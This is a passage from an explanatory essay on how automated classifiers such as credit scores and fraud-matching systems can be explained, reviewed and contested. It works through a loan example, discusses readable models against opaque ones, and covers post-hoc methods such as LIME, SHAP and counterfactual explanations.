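# Explaining automated classifications, and whether people can review and contest them

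## What a classifier does and what it means to explain, review or contest its decision

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of several categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants by whether they expect them to repay, public bodies use them to pick out benefit claims that may be wrong, and online platforms use them to find accounts that break their rules. Some classifiers consist of rules that officials wrote and programmers turned into software. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from records of past cases. The person being classified is called the decision subject, and the organisation that acts on the result is called the deployer. The deployer may have bought the classifier from another company.

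Classifiers make mistakes, and a mistake can cost someone a loan or a benefit payment. The usual remedies are to explain the decision, have someone review it, or let the person affected contest it. These remedies overlap less than their names suggest. An explanation can be accurate and still give the person affected nothing to object to, and a reviewer can look carefully at a case and miss the error. Following a single decision from the recorded data to the result helps show why.

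### From a record to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score, a single number that summarises the case, and compare it with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from one category to the other. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses body mass index as an example. The score is weight divided by the square of height, and treating a score above 30 as a sign of diabetes risk turns it into a classifier. Scores from machine learning usually estimate the probability of an outcome the deployer cannot yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Researchers call this outcome the target.

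Take an invented lender. It estimates the chance of repayment from an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments on her credit record and her years in her present job:

z = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.3 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

The logistic function then converts z into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

While z can be any number, p always lies between 0 and 1, and a z of 0 corresponds to a p of 0.5. Here z is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. This method is called logistic regression, and the online course chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* presents it as a standard way to build a score. The lender approves the loan if p is at least 0.7, which means z is at least 0.847.

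An applicant earns 50,000 euros and has spent five years in her job. Her record shows three missed payments, but they belong to someone else. Her z is −2 + 2.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1, so her estimated chance of repayment is 0.525, and the lender refuses her.

| | Recorded data | True data |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 50 | 50 |
| Years in job | 5 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 0 |
| z | 0.1 | 1.0 |
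| Probability of repayment | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

Anyone with a calculator can check this arithmetic, so the formula is a readable model (researchers say "interpretable"). A model is opaque if its calculation is too large or complex for a person to follow, or if its owner keeps it secret.

### False positives and false negatives

A classifier with two categories can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that it wrongly puts in the category it is meant to detect, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly leaves out. If the lender is looking for people who will repay, a loan to someone who defaults is a false positive, and a refusal to someone who would have repaid is a false negative. In fraud detection, the category of interest is fraud, so the false positive is the error that hurts an innocent person.

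In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched airline travel data against its own records to find people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. This was a data match rather than a learned model, but it sorted people in the same way. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By late July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 of them. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible after all, which means roughly 61% of the closed cases were false positives.

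Statisticians define the false positive rate as the share of all *eligible* people whom the classifier flags, which is different from that 61%. Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and 14,400 is about 0.2% of that number. A deployer could truthfully quote either percentage, but they leave very different impressions. Neither measures how many ineligible claimants the match missed.

Nobody can know whether the refusal in the loan example was a false negative, because the lender will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be wrong. It can fail to match the true state of affairs, as it would if the lender refused an applicant who would have repaid. It can also fail to match what the deployer's own threshold requires, given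 the correct facts and the correct probability. If the formula's estimates are right, about 27 in every 100 applicants like her would default even with a clean record, so she may or may not have been a good borrower. The refusal was still wrong by the lender's own threshold, and she can argue this without proving that she would have repaid.

### Where errors enter

The applicant's trouble began with an error in the record, before any calculation. Such errors are common in credit files. In a study released in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission had a nationally representative sample of consumers check their credit reports. One in five disputed an error and had at least one report changed as a result. The credit score changed for 13%, and 5% had errors that may have affected their chance of getting credit or the terms they got. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a US advocacy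 group, describes "mixed files", which contain information about other people, as a continuing problem. Corrections may also have become harder to get. The news organisation ProPublica analysed federal complaint data up to February 2026 and found that two of the three big US credit bureaus had sharply cut the share of complaints they resolve in the customer's favour.

People often cannot see errors of this kind. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a loan applicant typically knows only the data she entered, while the lender also draws on credit histories and public records, which may concern a different person with the same name. Records can also be literally true but misleading. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver.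 In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee.

Even if the record is right, the model may predict badly in general, or its general pattern may not fit the person at hand. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue partly from a vegan diet, since vegan food tends to contain less iron. One vegan patient has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. Even if the model were 95% accurate and its pattern held for most vegans, this patient would have good reason to think his prediction was among the 5% that are wrong.

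The threshold is a separate source of error. If the lender approved at 0.5, the same formula would have given the applicant her loan even with the false record. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors, which makes sense when false positives and false negatives are equally serious. According to *Classification*, a deployer for whom false positives are much more serious should set it higher. A higher threshold means fewer loans to people who default and more refusals of people who would have repaid. The threshold can also change how fair a classifier looks. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), which takes credit lending as its reference case, notes that common fairness measures assess the model together with a specific decision rule, so changing the rule can change the result even when every score stays the same.

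Finally, the classifier may be predicting the wrong thing. Lenders care about creditworthiness, but no database records it directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how a developer might replace it with the probability of missing a payment, which a model can learn to predict. Sometimes the replacement is a poor one. A well-known US healthcare algorithm was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but its developers used healthcare costs as the target. Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that more data only makes a model better at capturing the flawed target. Whether a classifier measures what its users say it measures is a question of construct validity.

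Identifying each of these errors requires different evidence. The applicant can easily spot a false missed payment if somebody shows her the record. She cannot tell from her own case whether the formula predicts well across thousands of borrowers, and testing the formula against repayment data cannot show whether repayment was the right thing to predict.

### Four purposes of explanation

"Explain the decision" can mean several things, depending on who is asking and how they intend to use the answer. Huang and Grote distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. When a person takes part in the decision, explaining it can also mean helping that reviewer.

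Justifying the use of a system means showing that the system as a whole is reliable, treats groups fairly, and relies on considerations the deployer may legitimately use. Huang and Grote place this burden on developers and deployers, with experts doing the testing and auditing, because ordinary people cannot reasonably do it. The public should receive assurance that competent people have done this work. From a good justification, the loan applicant would learn a lot about the lender's formula but would not learn about the error in her file.

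A reviewer at the lender has the narrower problem of whether to accept this particular output. The most useful explanation shows when to distrust the output, for instance by revealing that the refusal depends on three missed payments, which somebody could verify. It may also matter when the reviewer sees the output. In the experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged cases from testimonies with support from an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, judgments made before participants saw it were closer to the testimonies.

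Recourse is information on how to get a better decision in future. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. Such advice assumes that the decision was sound and that the decision subject is the one who should change. That assumption is false for the loan applicant, because the debts counted against her are somebody else's. Advice to keep up her payments for a few years would not address that mistake.

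Contestability is the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revised. Huang and Grote define it a little more narrowly, as the decision subject receiving enough information to support a demand that the deployer withdraw the decision. They count information as sufficient if it would trigger a review, which is a lower bar than evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. They describe the relationship as adversarial, since a deployer may prefer that nobody finds its errors. An explanation designed for recourse can be a poor tool for contesting, because advice about the future has to concern things people can change, such as income, whereas grounds for complaint often involve things they cannot, such as race or age. The loan applicant needs only a copy of the data the lender used, which would let her see the three missed payments and object even if she never learned the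 weights in the formula.

### Review before the decision and review on appeal

Human review means that a person examines a classifier's output and has the power to change it. The review can happen before the decision takes effect, with someone checking each output, or afterwards, when the person affected appeals.

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue by analogy with courts that humans should be involved mainly at the appeal stage. This is cheaper, because only some people appeal. They also think that human involvement in the initial decision can often make it worse, because people are less consistent than algorithms and may have their own biases. An appeal also brings in new information. In their example, an algorithm may reasonably consider the distance between a kidney donor and recipient, but a human reviewer might decide that the usual rule should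 not apply to a patient in Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland.

In the loan example, a reviewer who checks the refusal before it goes out has no new information, only the file the formula used. The reviewer has no particular reason to doubt the three missed payments, but the applicant does. However, an appeal only helps people who make one, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that people with more resources may be more likely to appeal. They suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders.

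An appeal also comes after the harm has started, as it did in the HMRC case. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for evidence of continuing UK employment before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The National Audit Office found that this made eligible families more likely to lose their payments while they tried to prove where they lived. A check of other records could have caught many of the false flags. For example, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic had no return flight in the data, and 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry turned out to be eligible. HMRC has since restored the early check and now gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends payments. Marks reported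 that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed since the restart were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout.

Some claimants whom HMRC had found ineligible asked it to reconsider and sent more evidence, and a number of them got the finding reversed.

### Four views

There are four main views about what deployers should do. The strictest on the technical side is that they should use only readable models for serious decisions, so that others can check the calculation. The lender's formula meets this standard. The applicant was still refused, but the formula makes clear how much her missed payments counted against her.

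Others would permit opaque models as long as the deployer supplies a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. The explanation might assign each input a share of the score (a feature attribution) or list changes to the inputs that would have led to approval (a counterfactual explanation).

A third group doubts that the benefits of explanations outweigh their drawbacks and would rather test classifiers thoroughly, for example by having independent institutions establish that the classifiers are safe. Huang and Grote object that this leaves out the individual's agency. The remaining view is that a human should make the decision, whatever model is used.

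Part of this disagreement is about facts. Post-hoc explanations are of little use unless they are faithful, meaning they describe what the model computed. A human decision-maker offers little protection if people tend to accept a machine's output even when the evidence justifies rejecting it, which is known as automation bias. It is also unclear how often an explanation gives someone like the loan applicant grounds to get a decision reversed, rather than just grounds for suspicion. The rest is about who has the authority to choose the target and the threshold, and whether the people subject to them have any say.

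## The case for using only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the first full statement of the strictest view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that organisations making serious decisions about people should stop trying to explain opaque models and use readable ones instead.

The main argument for readable models is that they don't need a separate explanation, because people can follow the calculation itself. If a post-hoc explanation agrees with an opaque model only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a person reading about her own case cannot tell whether it is one of them. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, the deployer could use it to make decisions and discard the model.

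Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if people enter 1% of them incorrectly, roughly 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to weigh the charge separately.

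Rudin suggested two possible rules for policymakers. The stricter one would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often readable models perform as well as opaque ones.

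### How readable models work

The simplest kind is a short list of rules. A program called CORELS produced the following list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict an arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
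- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates on the Florida data. A decision tree works much like this list, except that each answer can lead to a different next question.

Good short lists are hard to find. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, add one question at a time without looking for the best tree overall, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

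share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, the program keeps an extra rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS discard most of them unseen. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scorecard assigns points to each fact about a person and adds them up. The hypothetical lender's formula from the previous section becomes a scorecard if we multiply it by ten and drop the constant. The approval threshold of 0.7 then falls between 28 and 29 points.

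| | Points | Applicant, recorded data | Applicant, true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 2,000 euros of yearly income | +1 | 25 | 25 |
| Each missed payment | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| Each year in present job | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 21 | 30 |
| Decision (29 or more: approve) | | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant is 8 points short and lost 9 for missed payments, so anyone with the scorecard can see that she would have passed if she had not missed any payments.

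The lender's weights happen to convert exactly to whole numbers. Rounding a formula's weights usually makes it less accurate, so a program called RiskSLIM searches directly for the best whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each item in the scorecard. One of its scorecards for predicting arrest after release has five items, all about age and prior arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 to a risk of 95.3%.

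In the lender's formula, a tenth missed payment costs exactly as much as the first. Additive models remove this restriction by giving each input its own curve:

z = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job)

The curve for missed payments might fall steeply at first and then flatten out. To score an applicant, a person adds up the heights of the curves at the applicant's values. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error the earlier ones left. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, each shown as a heat map.

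Images need another approach, since no pixel means anything by itself. A concept-based model first predicts concepts people have names for, such as the shape of a bird's beak, then classifies the bird from those concepts with a simple formula. Rudin describes a related design, the prototype network, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat look like those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks that Rudin's colleagues derived them from.

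### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

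*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* describes why a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying did not use neural networks. Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers this risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

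The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They were more worried about patterns they could not see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk too. The project used logistic regression instead, where the researchers could fix the asthma problem by changing one weight.

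Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms to data from 14,199 of these patients, using 46 inputs. The model showed the asthma pattern again, as well as two similar patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The heart-rate curve revealed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because everything in the normal range had been recorded as zero. Doctors could delete or redraw any of these curves. The model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), two opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

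This is strong evidence that being able to read a model can help people find a dangerous error before it hurts anyone. However, the asthma curve looks wrong only to someone who already knows that asthma is dangerous. Redrawing it also involves some guesswork, because most of the asthmatic patients received intensive care and the data cannot show what would have happened to them without it.

### Why a readable model probably exists

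In the pneumonia study, the readable model was also the most accurate. Rudin argues that we should expect readable models to do about as well as opaque ones on many problems because of model multiplicity, which means that many models fit the data equally well but disagree about individual cases. A second lender's formula might use quite different weights, predict repayment just as well overall, and approve the applicant whom the first lender refused, which could matter if she appeals. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

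*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a mathematical argument for when good models include simple ones, where a good model is one whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. Now place as many points as possible inside the set of good models, keeping them at least 2δ apart, and draw a ball of radius δ around each. If the balls fit inside the set, each one contains a simple model that is also good. The larger the set, the more balls fit, and the more simple models it must contain.

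Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise tends to make the set of models that perform about equally well large. Two borrowers with identical records can behave differently, so no model predicts repayment perfectly. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so developers turn to simpler types of model, and a larger share of these fall within the set. Rudin accepts that where the input fixes the right answer, as a photo of a chair always shows a chair, complex neural networks dominate, and she places images and language in this category.

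In an early example from credit scoring, Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 Fair Isaac ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque credit model and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as opaque ones on the contest data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

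The mathematical argument suggests that readable models are likely to exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. "Simple" also has a technical meaning in the argument. A polynomial of lower degree is simpler than one of higher degree, but a loan officer may be unable to read either. To find out what they would lose with a readable model, deployers have to compare models on data.

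### How much accuracy readable models give up

The best readable models predict almost as well on tabular data (data in rows and columns) as the opaque methods that most deployers have used. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, had an average AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real-world datasets, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM, an opaque method based on boosted trees.

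*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a similar result for one medical task. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large neural network. The explainable boosting machine scored the 88,413 people in the test set in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

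The simplest readable models are less reliable. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701, close to the 0.716 scored by XGBoost, an opaque method. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so much of the gap came from the choice of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking, so developers can't always pick the same one. It also found that methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train.

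The most serious challenge to Rudin's claim comes from recent results on *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The table shows results on the 38 classification datasets from the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), with win rates calculated from the ratings. The last column shows the average percentage by which error would fall if the listed model were replaced by the best model on each dataset.

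| Model | Elo | Expected win rate against the explainable boosting machine | Possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (readable) | 1,070 | 21% | 32% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 1,302 | – | 22% |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 1,365 | 59% | 20% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 1,400 | 64% | 19% |
| LimiX-2 (opaque) | 1,929 | 97% | 4% |

LimiX-2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables that can then make predictions on a new one without further tuning. Models of this kind now lead the benchmark by a wide margin. The comparison slightly favors the readable models, because the score of 1,302 comes from a combination of several explainable boosting machines, and a single tuned one scores 1,268.

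In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems. This no longer looks right for tabular data in general, but it may still hold for the noisiest problems, which include many decisions about people. TabICL, also a foundation model, gained almost nothing on the cardiovascular data. A lender would have to run the comparison on its own borrowers' data, as Rudin's weaker rule would require.

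Rudin also replies that benchmarks hold the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. By reading the models, the team found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

### Where readability runs out

Even an additive model becomes hard to read when it has enough inputs. Caruana and colleagues also built one to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. With 3,956 inputs, it was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They presented the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model. They argue that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven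 things in mind at once. Someone could check a single prediction by reading its most important terms, but could hardly be confident that there is no other rule like the asthma one among the rest.

Readable models are even harder to build for images and free text. A prototype network can show that it matched a bird's throat to the throat of a known sparrow, but it measures the similarity with an ordinary neural network that nobody can follow. In concept-based models, the steps between the pixels and the first named concept are just as hard to follow. Rudin regards readability as a matter of degree and would accept partly readable models where fully readable ones are impossible. For a platform that has to classify millions of written posts, much of the calculation would remain opaque.

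People can also read a model correctly and still draw wrong conclusions about the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, found that different ways of fitting additive models to the same data can produce contradictory curves. If many readable models fit equally well, which is the problem of model multiplicity, the curve for missed payments describes how this lender's model treats them, and another good model might treat them differently. As the loan applicant's case shows, a clear scorecard will also give the wrong answer when somebody else's debts are in the file.

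A model that people could read may be kept secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as readable if its owner published it. Companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to publish their models, and some argue that publication would let people game the score. Rudin answers that a well-designed credit score should be hard to game, because people would have to become better borrowers to raise it.

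### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

If readable models are safer partly because people can spot their errors, then seeing the model should help people spot them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

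In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. They were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, although following it would have made them more accurate. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result.

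The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that people had overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it the groups did not differ significantly.

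These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically review a model's decisions better when they can see its formula. It is less clear how far the results apply to loan officers or judges, since the participants were laypeople estimating prices, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that results might differ with experts or other kinds of model. The researchers suggest asking reviewers for their own judgment first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

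Readability may still help people find a model's faults before they rely on it. To design the experiments, the researchers needed apartments that the model would get badly wrong, and they found them by noticing in its formula how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem in the same way, by studying the whole model before using it on patients. Participants in the experiments, by contrast, judged apartments one at a time, with the formula on the screen beside each.

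## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

The participants in those experiments gained little from seeing the whole formula while they judged one apartment. Supporters of post-hoc explanation think most people affected by automated decisions are in a similar position. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why, but she probably could not get a usable answer from a full account of the lender's model. On this view, a deployer may keep an opaque model as long as each output comes with an explanation made for the person who will read it.

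Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the main statement of this view in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They write that an explanation can help the subject of a decision understand it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result. They argue that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic. It can be enough to tell a loan applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. They want deployers to give such explanations for approvals as well as refusals, even when a human took part in the decision.

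Counterfactual explanation has roots in the philosophy of knowledge, where a fact explains someone's belief if changing the fact would make him give up the belief. If a man trusts a colleague only because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains his trust, even if star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what a model's output depends on, but the model may still be wrong about the world.

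### Why keep an opaque model

One reason to use opaque models and explain them afterward is their accuracy. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. This argument is now stronger for tabular data because foundation models lead the TabArena benchmark. Wachter and colleagues note that a legal duty to explain a model's internal logic to lay people could rule out many standard methods.

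Keeping the explanation separate from the model also has a practical advantage. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a method that can explain any classifier lets developers compare very different models, and will still work on future ones. However, if a readable model is just as accurate on a lender's own data, as Rudin expects for many decisions about people, the lender gains no accuracy by keeping an opaque one.

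Deployers also want to keep their models secret from competitors and from people who might game them. A counterfactual reveals only a few of the facts one decision depended on, so Wachter and colleagues think it is less likely to give away trade secrets or other people's data. Some information still leaks. If the invented lender told its applicant that she needed either 14,940 euros more income or 7.47 more years in her job, she could work out that the formula treats a year in the job as worth 2,000 euros of income. Rounding the figures would make this harder.

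Many deployers cannot publish their model because it belongs to a supplier. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found that 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as having the greatest impact were third-party (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Some explanation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so deployers can use them without access to its internals.

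The last argument is that lay people need reasons more than they need a mechanism. Neural networks can have more than ten million parameters. Wachter and colleagues cite the same seven-item limit on memory that Rudin uses to argue for shorter models, but they conclude that deployers should leave the mechanism out of the explanation. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly tells deployers in *What goes into an explanation?* to consider whether they are writing for their own staff, the person affected or an auditor, since each may need a different level of detail.

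### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known post-hoc methods. It relies on the fact that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply for cases close to the one at hand, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, the program does the following:

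1. It lists the words in the message.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to these scores, using only a handful of words.

The weights in the linear formula are the explanation. More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

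Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the opaque model's score for an altered copy z and g(z) is the simple model's score for the same copy. The weight π(z) shrinks quickly as the copy gets further from the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which here rules out any formula with more than a fixed number of words. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

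Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would not have known that the classifier might fail on messages from elsewhere.

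LIME can only explain a classification in terms of features chosen beforehand. If a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, a list of important patches in the image will not reveal this. A linear formula may also fit badly if the opaque model is complicated even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. Wachter and colleagues are more doubtful about giving such explanations to lay people. A simple model that covers more cases will usually fit each of them less well. They also show that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance, even when it is the only input.

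### Sharing out the score

LIME's weights need not add up to the score they explain. Lundberg and Lee wanted weights that did, so they used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between a person's score and the average score.

Attributing a score to individual inputs is difficult because the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, an opaque model might lower a score by 1 only if an applicant has both a low income and missed payments. If we start with an applicant who has neither and add the low income first, the score doesn't change until we add the missed payments, so we attribute the whole drop to them. If we reverse the order, we attribute it to the low income. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns −0.5 to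 each input.

For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S, so the right-hand bracket is the change from also learning input i. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

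Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get nothing, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, its share must not fall. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. A model with three inputs has eight sets to consider, while the pneumonia model in the previous section, with 46 inputs, has about 70 trillion. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample.

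For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. The lender's formula is already readable, so we can test the explanation by checking it against the formula.

| | Average applicant | This applicant, recorded data | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 55 | 50 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
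| Missed payments | 0.5 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| Years in job | 6 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| z | 1.2 | 0.1 | | −1.10 |

Missed payments account for about two thirds of the difference, so an applicant who saw this table would have good reason to look at her credit record. The table does not show her what would have got her the loan. The contributions add up to the whole gap of 1.10 between her and an average applicant, but she needed only another 0.747 to reach the threshold.

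The numbers also depend on whom the lender compares her with. If the lender compared her with someone who had the same income and years in the job but no missed payments, her missed payments would account for −0.9 and the other inputs for 0. Both sets of numbers describe the formula correctly.

### Searching for a change that flips the decision

To train a classifier, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around to find counterfactuals. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the data about one person until the model gives the desired result, while changing as little as possible. The program looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

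λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

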